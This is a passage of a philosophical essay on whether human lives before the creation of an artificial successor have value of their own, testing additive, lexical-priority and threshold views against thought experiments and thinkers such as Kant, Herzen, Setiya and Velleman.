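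Greaves and MacAskill emphasise that their claims are only comparative, and they don't think the benefits we can provide in the near future are small in any absolute sense. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives. On the cautious estimate of how many people will ever live, spending the same amount on looking for the remaining large asteroids saves only 0.00003 lives, so bednets do more good. Someone who held the sole-source view couldn't give this reason for buying bednets. They would first have to ask whether the children who survive malaria will help to build the successor.

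All these calculations add up benefits to different people. Some philosophers think we shouldn't do this, or should do it only when the benefits matter about equally to each person. They might rather save one child than slightly raise the chance that trillions of people will exist. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermists should challenge such views directly instead of trying to accommodate them. This is good advice, because the number of future people gives little support to strong longtermism if we can't add up the benefits to them.

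For anyone who does add, we can represent the outweighing claim with some invented numbers. Let the good era be worth 10, the miserable era −10 and the successor 1,000,000:

- History A is worth 10 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,010.
- History B is worth −10 + 1,000,000 = 999,990.
- History C is worth 10.
- History D is worth −10.

So A > B > C > D. The ranking fits what most people think about A and B, and about C and D, although it also puts B far above C. Rounding the numbers to the nearest thousand removes all the happiness and misery of many thousands of years. A and B both become 1,000,000 and C and D both become 0, which is how the sole-source view ranks them. This may be why people so easily mistake one view for the other.

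### Fussy and easygoing views of the future

It isn't obvious what it means to say that one history is worth a million and another ten. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain such numbers in terms of gambles. A future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. Similarly, if A is worth 1,000,010 and C is worth 10, we should give up a guarantee of C for any chance of A greater than 1 in 100,001, even if we would die out soon if the gamble failed. Many people would refuse this gamble. If they have thought about it carefully, they have a reason to give C a much higher value relative to A.

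This disagreement is part of a more general one about how close an ordinary good future would come to the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if it holds that a wide range of likely futures are nearly as good as the best, and fussy if it holds that very few are. One test is to imagine that humanity survives but that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcome, whatever that is. A view is fussy if it implies that a future worth more than half as much as the best would then be very unlikely, with a probability of perhaps less than 1 per cent.

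The main test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy and free to live almost however they like. There is no war, animals hardly suffer, and nature has recovered. An easygoing liberal will think that we could hardly ask for more. But if value increases in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Exactly how people used those resources would also matter, because the best experiences may be many times better than merely pleasant ones that take the same resources to produce.

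Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that putting an upper limit on value usually doesn't make a view easygoing. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, there are probably so many alien civilisations that humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, value still rises almost in proportion to what we achieve.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose we add up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, and one common-sense utopia gets us more than halfway to the limit on goodness. If we treat bad things the same way, one equally large solar system full of misery gets us more than halfway to the limit on badness. A civilisation that made billions of galaxies happy but overlooked that one solar system would then achieve less than half of the best possible value.

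They do find one type of view that is probably easygoing, on which we subtract the bad things from the good before applying the limit. Oddly, though, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, this view would rank the future no better than extinction, yet adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. They therefore think the true view is probably fussy. Their argument is persuasive for views that assign a number to every possible future, but they set aside views on which some futures aren't comparable at all.

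The world as it is may score very close to 0 on both fussy views and the sole-source view, but the reasons can be entirely different. A classical utilitarian, who thinks happiness is good wherever it occurs, is fussy because there could be so much more of it. The sole-source view doesn't have to be fussy. If any successor would be good enough, and somebody is almost certain to build one, then on this view nearly every likely future is as good as possible.

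A future can also contain value even if its score is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures that fall far short of the best would still be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". On the numbers above, C has about 0.00001 of the value of A, but its people are just as happy as the people in A and have the same friendships, and A's greater value doesn't make their lives any worse.

### Higher and lower goods

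If the successor's value is large but finite, enough ordinary happiness will be worth more. A history with 100,000 good eras in a row and no successor would be worth 1,000,000, which is slightly more than B. Some people will object that no amount of human happiness could add up to something so magnificent.

They could give the successor lexical priority, with everything else only breaking ties. Let s(x) be the value of the successor in history x, and e(x) the value of everything else in it. Then

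x is better than y if s(x) > s(y), or if s(x) = s(y) and e(x) > e(y).

A and B contain the same successor, so A ranks above B because its era is happier. Neither C nor D contains a successor, so C ranks above D for the same reason. A and B both rank above C and D. The ranking is therefore A > B > C > D, the same as when we added the values. To tell the two views apart, we have to consider much longer eras, like the 100,000 good ones, or choices that involve risk.

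Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, examine the more general idea that some goods are superior to others. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Most pairs of goods aren't related in either way. If you prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, a few extra days in Copenhagen would probably change your mind.

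Derek Parfit thought that one good could be superior to another without being the only source of value. He claimed that a hundred years of ecstasy would give him a better life than an eternity in which the only good things were potatoes and Muzak, but that every day of that drab eternity would still have some value for him. Similarly, someone who thinks that a successor is superior to human happiness can hold that human happiness still has some value.

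A superior good can also have finite value, provided that each repetition of the lesser good adds so much less than the last that the total stays below some limit. Suppose the first happy century is worth 10, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on. The total approaches 20 but never reaches it, so a successor worth 25 would be better than any number of happy centuries. This is mathematically sound but morally rather strange, because it is hard to see why a child's happiness should be worth less if other children were happy a thousand years earlier.

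Philosophers often argue against superiority with a long series of small steps. One such series starts with a magnificent successor civilisation, followed by one that is very slightly less happy and less intelligent, and so on down to a pleasant human village. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in such a series is weakly superior to the last, then at least one item is weakly superior to the next.

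The proof is easiest to follow with three items, X, Y and Z. Suppose that ten Xs are better than any number of Zs. If ten Xs are also better than any number of Ys, then X is weakly superior to Y. If they aren't, some number of Ys, say fifty, are at least as good as ten Xs. Those fifty Ys are then better than any number of Zs, so Y is weakly superior to Z. Either way, one item is weakly superior to the next, and we can repeat the reasoning to find such a pair in a series of any length.

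So somewhere between the successor and the village there are two civilisations that we could hardly tell apart, although enough civilisations like the better one would outrank any number like the other. Lexical priority has a consequence that is even harder to accept. According to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, it implies that somewhere in the series a single civilisation outranks any number of slightly worse ones.

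They suggest that we can respond either by denying that there are superior goods or by accepting that superiority is a less dramatic difference than it sounds. In their example, three things are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each extra copy of a thing adds half as much value as the copy before. Any number of copies of the thing worth 2 total less than 4, so a single thing worth 5 is better than all of them. But three copies of the thing worth 3 total 5.25, which is better than 5, and three copies of the thing worth 2 total 3.5, which is better than 3. The thing worth 2 is therefore strongly inferior to the thing worth 5, even though there is no sudden drop in value between them.

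This seems to me a good defence of modest kinds of superiority, but someone who wants strict lexical priority can't use it. The proof assumes that "better than" is transitive, so they could follow Temkin and deny that. Otherwise they have to say where the line falls, and why crossing it matters more than everything below it.

### Beings that matter more than we do

One could also resist the argument by denying that small steps lead from a successor down to us. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, asks whether there could be beings whose interests deserve more consideration than ours, just as most people think ours deserve more than a frog's. He considers whether such beings might have an important capacity that we can't imagine. A sea turtle may feel pleasure and pain, but it can't think about what is right. A successor might likewise have an equally important capacity that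 we lack.

If nobody could have this capacity to a small degree, the series of small steps would have a natural break. Someone who thinks only one thing matters, such as the capacity for pleasure, can reject the suggestion. Pluralists have less reason to, because they already think several capacities matter and they can't be sure that humans have them all. But Schwitzgebel admits that he can describe the possibility only abstractly, and we can't conclude from it that any particular machine would outrank us.

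A successor might also have much more of what we already have, such as joy, reason or the ability to enjoy a friendship, but this may not raise its moral standing. We don't normally think excitable people deserve more consideration than calm ones, or brilliant people more than everyone else. Perhaps, as Schwitzgebel suggests, everyone above some threshold counts equally. A superhuman being would then be our moral equal, unless the difference was so great that it became a difference in kind.

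He also describes an artificial person that might split into a hundred copies of itself and later merge back into one. There may be no definite answer to whether we should count its interests once, a hundred times or something in between, and for some purposes we might reasonably give it more weight than one human being.

Even if a successor had higher standing than we do, our lives would still matter, just as a frog's suffering matters now. Higher standing also doesn't make a being's existence good, because standing concerns how much its interests count, not whether its life is going well. Constant agony in a being with the highest possible standing would be terrible, and perhaps worse than the same agony in one of us.

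Someone could also rank preventing bad things above creating good ones. The philosopher Simon Knutsson describes a view on which no amount of a given good can make up for a certain amount of something bad. If the misery in History B reached that amount, B would be bad however magnificent its successor was, and C would be better than B. So anyone who ranks the successor first must explain why a great good should be at the top rather than the prevention of a great evil.

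### One choice, four answers

Suppose the good era is under way and has a 10 per cent chance of ending with a successor. A government could raise that chance by forcing everyone to work on the project, but this would turn the good era into the miserable one.

If we add up values, the policy loses 20, because the era goes from 10 to −10, and gains 1,000,000 multiplied by the rise in the chance of a successor. The policy therefore has the better expected result only if that chance rises by more than 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. On the product model, the expected value is now 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Under the policy it would be the new chance multiplied by 0.09, so the policy does better only if the new chance is more than 90 per cent.

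| View | Ranking of the histories | New chance at which the policy is better | If the chance stays at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, as a product | A > B > C = D | Above 90 per cent | The policy is worse |
| Outweighing | A > B > C > D | Above 10.002 per cent | The policy is worse |
| Lexical priority | A > B > C > D | Anything above 10 per cent | The policy is worse |
| Sole-source view | A = B > C = D | Anything above 10 per cent, at no cost | The policy is neither better nor worse |

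Someone who gives the successor lexical priority will agree about the policy with someone who holds the sole-source view, unless the policy leaves the chance of a successor unchanged. That would be rare, because almost any large policy makes a successor at least slightly more or less likely. So human happiness would hardly ever affect what a strict believer in lexical priority decides in practice, though she would still regard the misery as a real loss.

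Lexical priority has this result because we applied it to chances as well as to certain outcomes, which superiority alone doesn't require. The successor worth 25 was better than any number of happy centuries. But if the policy would turn a happy century worth 10 into a miserable one worth −10, it would have to raise the chance of this successor by more than 20/25, or 80 percentage points, to be worthwhile. So a person can think that a successor would be better than any amount of human happiness and still refuse to make people miserable for a small chance of one.

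Outweighing offers less protection than it may seem to. If the successor is worth S, the chance has to rise by more than 20/S to outweigh the misery of forced labour, and this threshold shrinks as S increases. For a successor worth a billion, any rise above 1 in 50 million is enough. The threshold never reaches 0, so the misery always counts, but that does little to help the people forced to work.

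Someone appalled by the policy could conclude that the successor is worth much less than a million. At a value of 100, for example, the chance would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points. Or they could accept the value of a million but deny that we may always do whatever has the best expected result. MacAskill says that his arguments about the value of the future don't assume that we should maximise the good by any means. A rule against forced labour could therefore forbid the policy even if it had the best expected result.

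## Whether anything before the achievement has value

A believer in lexical priority would still regret the misery of forced labour, but the nothing-before claim implies that there is nothing to regret. One good or bad event in the past would refute that claim, so we can test it without deciding how many things will be good once the successor exists.

### Torture and toothache

Suppose a gang tortures a man all night in a cellar, and he dies at dawn. Nobody else finds out, the gang would have lived the same lives anyway, and the man could never have helped to build a successor. If the nothing-before claim is true, nothing bad happened in the cellar. Torture usually has bad effects, such as frightening people and stopping them from working, but this torture has none that could affect the achievement. If the man's screams had woken an engineer who then had a useful idea, the torture would have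 been good as a means, with nothing bad to set against it.

The defender could say that the gang acted wrongly even though nothing bad happened, since some acts may be wrong whatever their results. But the defender then needs a different explanation of why torture wrongs its victim, because the usual one is that torture is terrible to undergo. Much suffering also involves no wrongdoing. A girl in the Stone Age might spend a week in agony from an abscess in her jaw. Nobody has wronged her, but it still seems that it would have been better if the abscess had healed on the first day.

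These cases present the defender with a dilemma:

1. Either some suffering before the achievement is bad for its own sake, or none is.
2. If none is, the man's night and the girl's week were bad only for their effects, if they had any.
3. If some is, the nothing-before claim is false, and anyone who still thinks that nothing good has happened yet must explain why earlier suffering counts when earlier happiness doesn't.

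A defender who chooses the first option can try to explain away our reaction. Animals that hated pain took more care of their bodies and left more descendants. We would therefore think pain is terrible whether or not it is, so our confidence is no evidence that it is.

But evolution can also explain why we admire intelligence and power, and why we want something of ours to outlast us. Those attitudes are a large part of what makes a successor look like a great achievement. If an evolutionary origin discredits our attitude to pain, it discredits them too, and the defender loses the reason for thinking that a successor would be good. To win the argument, the defender needs a premise about value that is more certain than that the girl's agony is bad, and it is hard to think of one.

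Another reply is that the pain was bad for the girl but didn't make the world worse. This distinction makes sense, but it could also apply to the successor. What goes well for the successor might be good only for the successor, and then its arrival wouldn't make the world better. If the defender says that the world is better when things go well for the successor, we can ask why it isn't also better when things go well for a girl.

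The best reply on the other side of the dilemma extends Singer's idea that satisfying a new desire only cancels the negative value of creating it. Perhaps all human happiness is relief of this kind, and a successor would be the first being to rise above zero. Schopenhauer's pessimism suggests something like this, since he thought that wanting what we don't have is painful and that we are bored as soon as we have nothing left to want. *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya 2014) calls this an exaggeration. A scientist can want very much to solve a problem without suffering because she hasn't solved it yet, and she can enjoy getting closer to the answer.

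Setiya also discusses John Stuart Mill's breakdown at 20. Mill's aim in life was to reform the world, but when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened at once, he realised that he wouldn't. If the best we can hope for is a life without suffering, it would be just as good never to have been born. Mill found an answer in Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a pleasure that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and that people could still enjoy after they had solved their worst problems.

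If Mill was right about that pleasure, some human happiness is more than relief. To take a more ordinary example, a couple can enjoy watching the sea on a warm evening without having been miserable that afternoon.

Even if all our happiness were relief, this wouldn't save the sole-source view. Suppose the miserable era is worth −10, the good era is worth −1 because people in it still get headaches, and the successor is worth 1,000. History A is then worth 999, B 990, C −1 and D −10. The view ranks A above B and C above D, as most people do. But it also implies that a planet with no people would be better than C, and that the best way to reach a successor is the one with the fewest people who can suffer. This is a form of pessimism about human life, and a defender of the view would have to argue for it separately.

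### The act, the successor and its life

The defender also has to say which part of the achievement is good. Suppose it is the act of creating the successor. Then whatever the successor does afterwards is as worthless as what people did before, and history would be equally good whether the successor broke down after a second or flourished for a billion years. The only valuable thing in history would also be a human act, which is an odd result for people who think that human activity matters only as a means.

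Creating something may matter because the product matters. Setiya argues that if there were no reason to listen to music or perform it, there would be no reason to compose it, although composing isn't just a means to listening. Similarly, if creating a successor is a great achievement, that is presumably because the successor is good or leads a good life.

Perhaps it is good simply that the successor exists. Imagine that the engineers finish it, switch it off before it has had a single thought, and leave it off for a billion years. It could have all the abilities its admirers hope for without ever using them. Anyone who wants a successor so that consciousness continues will think this one has failed. Someone else might value it as we might value a cathedral that nobody visits. But coral reefs and mountain ranges are also intricate and magnificent, and they have existed for a very long time.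 If existing without experience is enough to make the successor good, we need a reason why it isn't enough for a reef.

The value much more plausibly lies in the life the successor goes on to lead. This life would consist of many separate moments, such as making a discovery one day and listening to music the next, and human lives contain similar moments.

For example, suppose that in the year 3000 the successor works out for itself that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and is delighted. Suppose also that the Greek mathematician who worked this out more than two thousand years ago used the same proof, understood it just as well and felt the same delight. If the successor's discovery is good for its own sake, the Greek's seems to be good too, because two moments can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way that matters.

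The date of an experience doesn't seem to matter, since a headache is no worse in March than in April. It also doesn't seem to matter whether a mind is made of brain cells or computer chips. People like Sutton, who deny that human DNA is sacred, can't easily argue that having it makes a person's happiness worthless.

A better answer uses Moore's idea of organic unities and says that the successor's discovery might matter only as part of a much greater whole. But the Greek's discovery was also part of his life, perhaps of a friendship with other mathematicians, and of a history of mathematics that is still going on. These wholes may be less impressive than the successor's life, but a folk song isn't worthless because somebody later writes a symphony. The defender therefore needs a threshold below which a whole has no value, and has to say that these wholes fall below it.

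### A threshold for minds

Suppose that a mind must be above a certain level before anything in its life can be good or bad for its own sake. To test this idea, we can line up a series of minds, from an ordinary human with a capacity of 100 on an invented scale to the successor with a capacity of 10,000. Each mind is one point above the last, a difference too small for either neighbour to notice. Each spends one happy afternoon.

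If the human's afternoon is worth nothing and the successor's is worth something, there must be a first mind in the series whose afternoon has value. Suppose it is the mind at 5,000. Value might jump at this point, so that an afternoon is worth 0 at 4,999 and 1,000 at 5,000. This is hard to believe, because the two afternoons are almost exactly alike.

The defender can avoid the jump by letting value rise gradually from the threshold. An afternoon would then be worth 0 for every mind up to 5,000, 1 for the mind at 5,001, 2 for the next mind and so on, until it was worth 5,000 for the successor. The defender could add that the threshold is vague, just as there are children and adults but no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. These are good replies, and they show that a gradual series can't refute every threshold.

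However, the defender doesn't explain why value should start at around 5,000. By then the series has gone through 4,900 improvements, each as large as the next, and the defender says that none of them made a happy afternoon any better. There is a good case for a much lower threshold. Many people think that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing, such as a pebble. But human beings and many animals are above that threshold. The defender needs one that the successor reaches but no human being ever has.

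A threshold that high has strange consequences for pain. Imagine that a woman with toothache takes a drug that raises her capacity from 100 to 6,000 for one minute, and that the tooth hurts just as much before, during and after that minute. According to the defender, her pain is bad only while the drug is working, so we would have a reason to recommend an anaesthetic only for that minute. The defender could reply that such different minds may be unable to have the same pain, but would then be admitting that how pain feels is important, and ordinary toothache already feels awful.

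An entirely new capacity of the kind Schwitzgebel imagines would mark a natural break in the series. But it wouldn't make our lives worthless, just as our ability to think about what is right doesn't stop a turtle's pain from being bad.

Defenders might look to Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) for support. Kant imagines people who live like the shepherds of Arcadia, in perfect contentment and mutual affection. Because they have no rivals, they never develop their talents, and he says they would "hardly reach a higher worth than their beasts". So he thinks we should be grateful for vanity and greed, which drive us to develop our talents.

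This judgment is harsh, but it is much weaker than what the defender needs. Kant compares the worth of the shepherds with that of sheep, and doesn't say that either is zero. He ranks the shepherds so low because they never develop their reason, and he thinks that people who compete and quarrel have begun to develop theirs. A line between the shepherds and the Greek mathematician leaves many people above it.

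### Value that is always postponed

A threshold just above us raises another problem, because the successor may be just below somebody else's. If an AI is as far above us as we are above rodents, there could be another AI as far above the first. If we matter only because we can produce something better, the first AI may matter only for the same reason. We can set out the problem in steps:

1. Each generation matters only because it produces the next one.
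2. This is also true of the successor, whose task is to produce its own successor, and of every generation after that.
3. So no generation is good for its own sake.
4. Something that matters only as a means has no value unless it leads, sooner or later, to something that is good for its own sake.
5. So no generation has any value, however long the series continues.

If each generation has value only because it helps the next, and this continues forever, then the final value of all the generations is 0 + 0 + 0 and so on, which is still 0. Similarly, a banknote that could be exchanged only for another note of the same kind would be worthless, however many you collected. Aristotle had a similar worry about desires that never reach anything we want for its own sake. The postponement problem suggests that value has to be realised somewhere if it is to be realised at all, but not that everything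 must have the same end.

A defender can reject the second step by saying that the series ends with a successor so good that nothing could be better, but it isn't clear that there could be one. Vander Laan (2018), in *The Paradox of the End without End*, raises a related puzzle about the Christian belief that human beings will live for ever and have an ultimate end, meaning the highest good they can attain. If we can reach this end in a finite time, some longer-lasting state would be better, so it isn't the highest good, but if the end is to have some good for ever, we never reach it. A successor seems to face the same difficulty, because if each year of its life is good, two billion years would be better than one billion.

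The defender doesn't have to claim that the successor is the best possible being. It could be good for its own sake and also create something better. That would solve the postponement problem, but if a generation can be good in itself even when it produces a better one, the same could be true of ours. A teacher, for example, may live a happy life and also prepare her pupils to do greater things than she ever will.

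The second half of Vander Laan's puzzle depends on treating a good life as something that has to be finished before it has value. If you are going to be happy for ever, you will never complete your happiness, but you can be happy today. Setiya explains the difference by distinguishing telic from atelic activities. A telic activity, such as walking home or writing an essay, aims at an end point. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such point, so you can stop doing it but can't complete it. He finds the same contrast in Aristotle, who observes that someone who is learning something has not yet learned it, whereas someone who is seeing something has already seen it.

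Creating a successor is a telic activity. If it is the only thing that matters to the people doing it, they are trying to finish the only thing that gives them a purpose. Setiya thinks there is something self-defeating about relating to all our aims in this way, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". He thinks Mill made this mistake, and recommends that we care more about atelic activities. A scientist, for example, could try to solve problems partly so that she can spend her life doing science.

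Setiya doesn't rule out that a completed achievement could be the only thing with value. He says that telic activities may be good for their own sake, and that we would be wrong to deny it. He also thinks, though not confidently, that the best life would be one in which we could treat them purely as means. So his distinction can't prove that creating a successor has no value. But it does remove one reason for thinking that nothing has value yet, which is that humanity hasn't finished anything that matters. Two friends who went for a walk by the Nile four thousand years ago had whatever was good about the walk while they were walking, without having to finish anything.

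The philosopher Moritz Schlick had a similar idea in 1927. Pollard (2021) explains in *Moritz Schlick on the value of play* that Schlick's *On the Meaning of Life* was a reply to the pessimism of his time. Much of life consists of work we do to stay alive, and if we stay alive only to do more work, we are postponing everything worthwhile within a single life. Schlick's answer was play, by which he meant any activities, not just games, that "carry their own purpose and value within them". According to the encyclopedia entry *Schlick, Moritz*, he thought that anyone who acts out of joy in acting is young in the sense that matters, whatever their age. A carpenter who loves making tables is playing in Schlick's sense, even though she also gets paid.

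A critic could object that doing something for its own sake doesn't make it valuable. A man may love spending his days counting blades of grass, and it may still be worthless. Schlick's definition therefore doesn't settle whether play is good. But the successor will also need to do things that are worth doing at the time, or its whole life will be preparation. If playing with ideas can be worthwhile for the successor, we need a reason to think that playing in the sand can't be worthwhile for a child.

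Landau (1995), in *The Paradox of the End*, asks what happens when we reach our goals. We feel that our efforts have a point while we are striving for something, but we often feel empty once we have it. So perhaps we should try to reach our goals, because otherwise we would have no purpose, and also try not to reach them, because then we would lose our purpose. Landau suggests that the real end is the striving, and that the goal is a means of giving it direction. But once we see this, the goal no longer seems important, so it can't give meaning to the striving.

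He illustrates this with a new ending to the story of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill for ever. One day the rock stays at the top, and Sisyphus is overjoyed. He has a long sleep and admires the view, but eventually he gets restless, pushes the rock down the hill himself and starts again.

The engineers who complete a successor might feel like this the next morning. Landau describes several ways of coping, but most of them don't help a defender of the sole-source view. One is to choose an end that we can approach but never reach, like perfect knowledge in Plato or God in the monotheistic religions. If the successor were an end of that kind, the engineers would never run out of things to do, but on the sole-source view there would never be any value. Another is to act from duty, so that success matters less. That would be a strange attitude to take toward the only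 thing in history that is good. A third is to do things for their own sake, as the Stoics said we should be virtuous. The engineers could do this and might feel much better, but the defender would have to tell them that their work had no value in itself.

The defender can fairly reply that Landau is mostly describing how people feel. If a doctor spends her life trying to end malaria and feels lost when she succeeds, it doesn't follow that ending malaria was a pretext. Millions of children are still alive, and they matter much more than her mood. Landau's reversal of means and ends is convincing for goals we invent to keep ourselves busy, such as climbing a hill, but less so for goals that matter to somebody else, such as creating a successor whose life goes well. Landau himself says that the paradox couldn't arise while most people's main concern was to survive. So his argument doesn't show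 that a successor would lack value. But the successor, like the doctor's success, would have value because of what happens in the lives it makes possible.

### Those who work for later generations

People who feel uneasy about making a successor the point of history often think it is morally wrong to treat everyone who lived earlier as a means to someone else's benefit.

The comparison with a house comes from Kant's *Idea for a Universal History*, which argues that nature intends human beings to develop their reason completely. Life is too short for one person to do this, so each generation has to pass on what it has learned. Kant's goal is a perfectly just state in a peaceful league of nations rather than an artificial successor, but the structure is much the same. He finds it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will live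 in the building that a long line of ancestors worked on without meaning to. But he says this is necessary, however puzzling, if individuals die and only the species can develop its abilities perfectly.

In places Kant sounds as if he accepts the nothing-before claim, but he doesn't think that the past is neutral. He says that everything good that doesn't rest on a morally good disposition is "nothing but pretense and glittering misery", and that humanity will remain in this condition until states stop threatening one another. Misery is bad, not neutral. His puzzlement that earlier generations don't get to live in the house they build also makes sense only if life can go well or badly for them. Otherwise they would have no good fortune to miss.

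McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, uses "chronological unfairness" for the objection that progress is unfair to earlier people. He distinguishes it from the objection that endless improvement would be endlessly unsatisfying, which is closer to the postponement problem. He also discusses Kant's former pupil J. G. Herder, who had already attacked the idea that history is one long common project. Herder thought that every society, ancient Egypt included, has its own standards of virtue and happiness and can live up to them.

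If living up to one's own standards were enough to live well, Herder's point would help to refute the claim that nothing before the achievement has value. It isn't always enough, because a society could have cruel standards and meet them all. But refuting the claim only requires that some people in the village were kind to each other and enjoyed it, and that this was good.

Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, made the moral objection much more forcefully. After seeing governments crush the revolutions of 1848, he came to distrust people who justify present suffering by appealing to a glorious future. In *From the Other Shore*, he says that an infinitely remote goal is a trap, and that a goal should be closer and should at least offer the worker a wage or some pleasure in the work.

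Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, takes up this complaint in an essay on Herzen in The New York Review of Books. According to Berlin, Herzen thought that abstractions such as progress and national unity had become "new idols", and that people would kill for them as senselessly as earlier people killed for the church or the monarchy. Herzen contrasted these abstractions with what living individuals want, such as particular freedoms and a reward for the day's work. Berlin himself often warned against sacrificing living people to a perfect society that may never arrive.

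Herzen and Berlin give several reasons to distrust remote goals, and they have different implications for the sole-source view. One is that the suffering is certain while the benefit is speculative. This is a good practical warning, but a defender of the view can accept it completely. If forced labour probably won't produce a successor, it is a bad means. And if the engineers expect to finish next year, the goal isn't remote.

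Another reason is that the people who make the sacrifices aren't the people who benefit. Berlin reports that Herzen thought this was true of the art and learning of his own class, which had brought most of humanity nothing but suffering. Herzen thought the poor might be justified in destroying it all, although he dreaded the prospect. His complaint is about unfairness, so it could be correct even if everyone agreed that the art was magnificent.

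The claim that the sacrifice is unfair is easy to confuse with the claim that earlier lives have value. Suppose a king forces ten thousand people to build a canal that only their great-grandchildren will use. This is unfair to the builders. Now suppose they volunteer instead, because they love their families and enjoy working together. Nobody has treated them unfairly, but their enjoyment may still be good and their blisters bad. So a defender of the sole-source view can't answer Herzen just by promising that nobody will have to work on a successor against their will. That promise addresses the unfairness, but if the volunteers' happiness is good, it is still false that nothing before the achievement has value.

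It is less clear whether the unfairness to the king's builders would refute the claim. Unfairness seems to require that the builders lost something worth having, because it isn't unfair to deprive people of something worthless. A defender could again distinguish what is good for someone from what makes the world better. On this view, the builders lost years that would have been good for them, so the king treated them unfairly, but the world was no worse. This is consistent as long as the defender also denies that the unfairness itself made the world worse, since otherwise something bad would have happened before the achievement.

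The defender would therefore have to say that the king wronged ten thousand people, that they lost much of what was good in their lives, and that leaving them alone wouldn't have been better in any way. Very few people who share Herzen's anger could believe this. Berlin writes that Herzen kept his faith in "the values of life for its own sake" even when he had lost most of his political hopes. If Herzen was right about those values, the king's builders would have had something good at home, whether or not anyone ever used the canal.

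## Whether a later achievement gives value to earlier lives

A defender who wants to avoid calling the canal builders' lives worthless can say that their lives mattered because people eventually used the canal. Applied to all of history, the claim is that earlier lives matter, but only because of what they lead to. This is much easier to believe than the sole-source view, and many people already think something like it about themselves. A woman whose first three businesses fail may say that the success of the fourth made the bad years worthwhile. We can begin with what later success does for a single life, and then ask whether a successor could do the same for humanity.

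### The order of events in a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters and a miserable old age. The good and bad moments match exactly, so both lives contain the same total well-being. Most people still think the life that improves is better to have. If they are right, the value of a life depends on more than the sum of the values of its moments.

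Velleman thinks the value of a success depends on how it fits into the rest of a person's life, not on its date. A politician offered ten years of success would probably not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties if he knew nothing else about them. He would start to care if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow climb and the earlier one just before a collapse. How the events are connected also matters. An election victory would reward his years of struggle, whereas a lottery win would make them irrelevant, even if it left him just as happy from day to day.

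People also think it is important to learn from their misfortunes, although they could often learn something equally useful from a book. Velleman points out that the misfortune's usefulness can't explain this, because the value of a means doesn't add to the value of its end. If it did, we ought to reach all our goals by the longest possible route, since each extra step would add value. He thinks the lesson matters because it changes the misfortune's place in the person's life. The misfortune was just as bad when it happened, but it no longer spoils the life as a whole.

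Like Bradley, he therefore denies that later success can make an earlier time, such as a hard childhood, better. It can improve only the life as a whole. On this account, people have one kind of interest in being well off at particular moments and another in having a good life, and we can't calculate how good a life is from how good its moments are.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, agrees that the connections between events matter more than when the events happen, and gives examples in which improvement over time has no value by itself. Suppose a man has a wonderful Friday evening, drinks too much, and feels ill on Saturday and slightly less ill on Sunday. On another weekend he wakes up on Friday with a hangover, slowly recovers, and has an equally wonderful time on Sunday. It is hard to believe that the second weekend is better, even though it improves while the first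 gets worse. Similarly, if two equally successful people drink a weekly glass of wine, and one enjoys it more each year while the other enjoys it less, neither has a better life for that reason.

For Dorsey, an upward slope is usually a sign of something else valuable, such as the success of a long project. The sign isn't always reliable. John Riggins, an American football player, had his greatest success at 33, and Jack McKeon, a baseball manager, had his in his seventies. Both had excellent careers, and McKeon's wasn't better just because its peak came later.

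Of the four histories, B, in which ages of misery end with a magnificent successor, improves most sharply. If improvement were good in itself, B would have an advantage over A, and we would have a reason to make people miserable first. On Dorsey's account there is no such reason, because sharp improvement is only evidence that something good may have happened.

### Two plant breeders

We can test these ideas on two lives that feel exactly the same. Ana and Clara each spend 20 years breeding a wheat that resists a deadly fungus. The work takes great skill but is lonely, so each year of it is worth 2 to them, while a year of teaching would have been worth 5. Both then enjoy 20 years of retirement worth 6 a year. Each woman posts her only seeds to a seed bank on the day she dies, so she never learns what happens to them. Ana's seeds arrive and her wheat feeds millions of people, but Clara's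 burn when the lorry catches fire.

The moments of each life add up to 20 × 2 + 20 × 6 = 160. Many people will still say Ana had the better life, because Clara gave up so much for nothing.

Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, calls the principle behind this judgment the Not-for-Naught View. On this view, a person's life goes better for her if her sacrifices turn out not to have been in vain. Each breeder gave up 3 a year for 20 years, or 60 in total. Success can make up for some or all of this loss, but no more. Leaving aside any further value her success may have for her, Ana's life is therefore worth at most 160 + 60 = 220, the same as 20 years of teaching followed by the same retirement. Clara's is still worth 160.

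If Velleman were willing to use such numbers, he would credit the extra 60 to Ana's life as a whole. Dorsey shows that we could instead credit it to her working years, so that each was worth 5 rather than 2 because it belonged to a project that succeeded. Her life still comes to 20 × 5 + 20 × 6 = 220, but this is now the sum of the values of its years. So we can agree with Velleman about which lives are better and still think that the value of a life is the total value of its moments.

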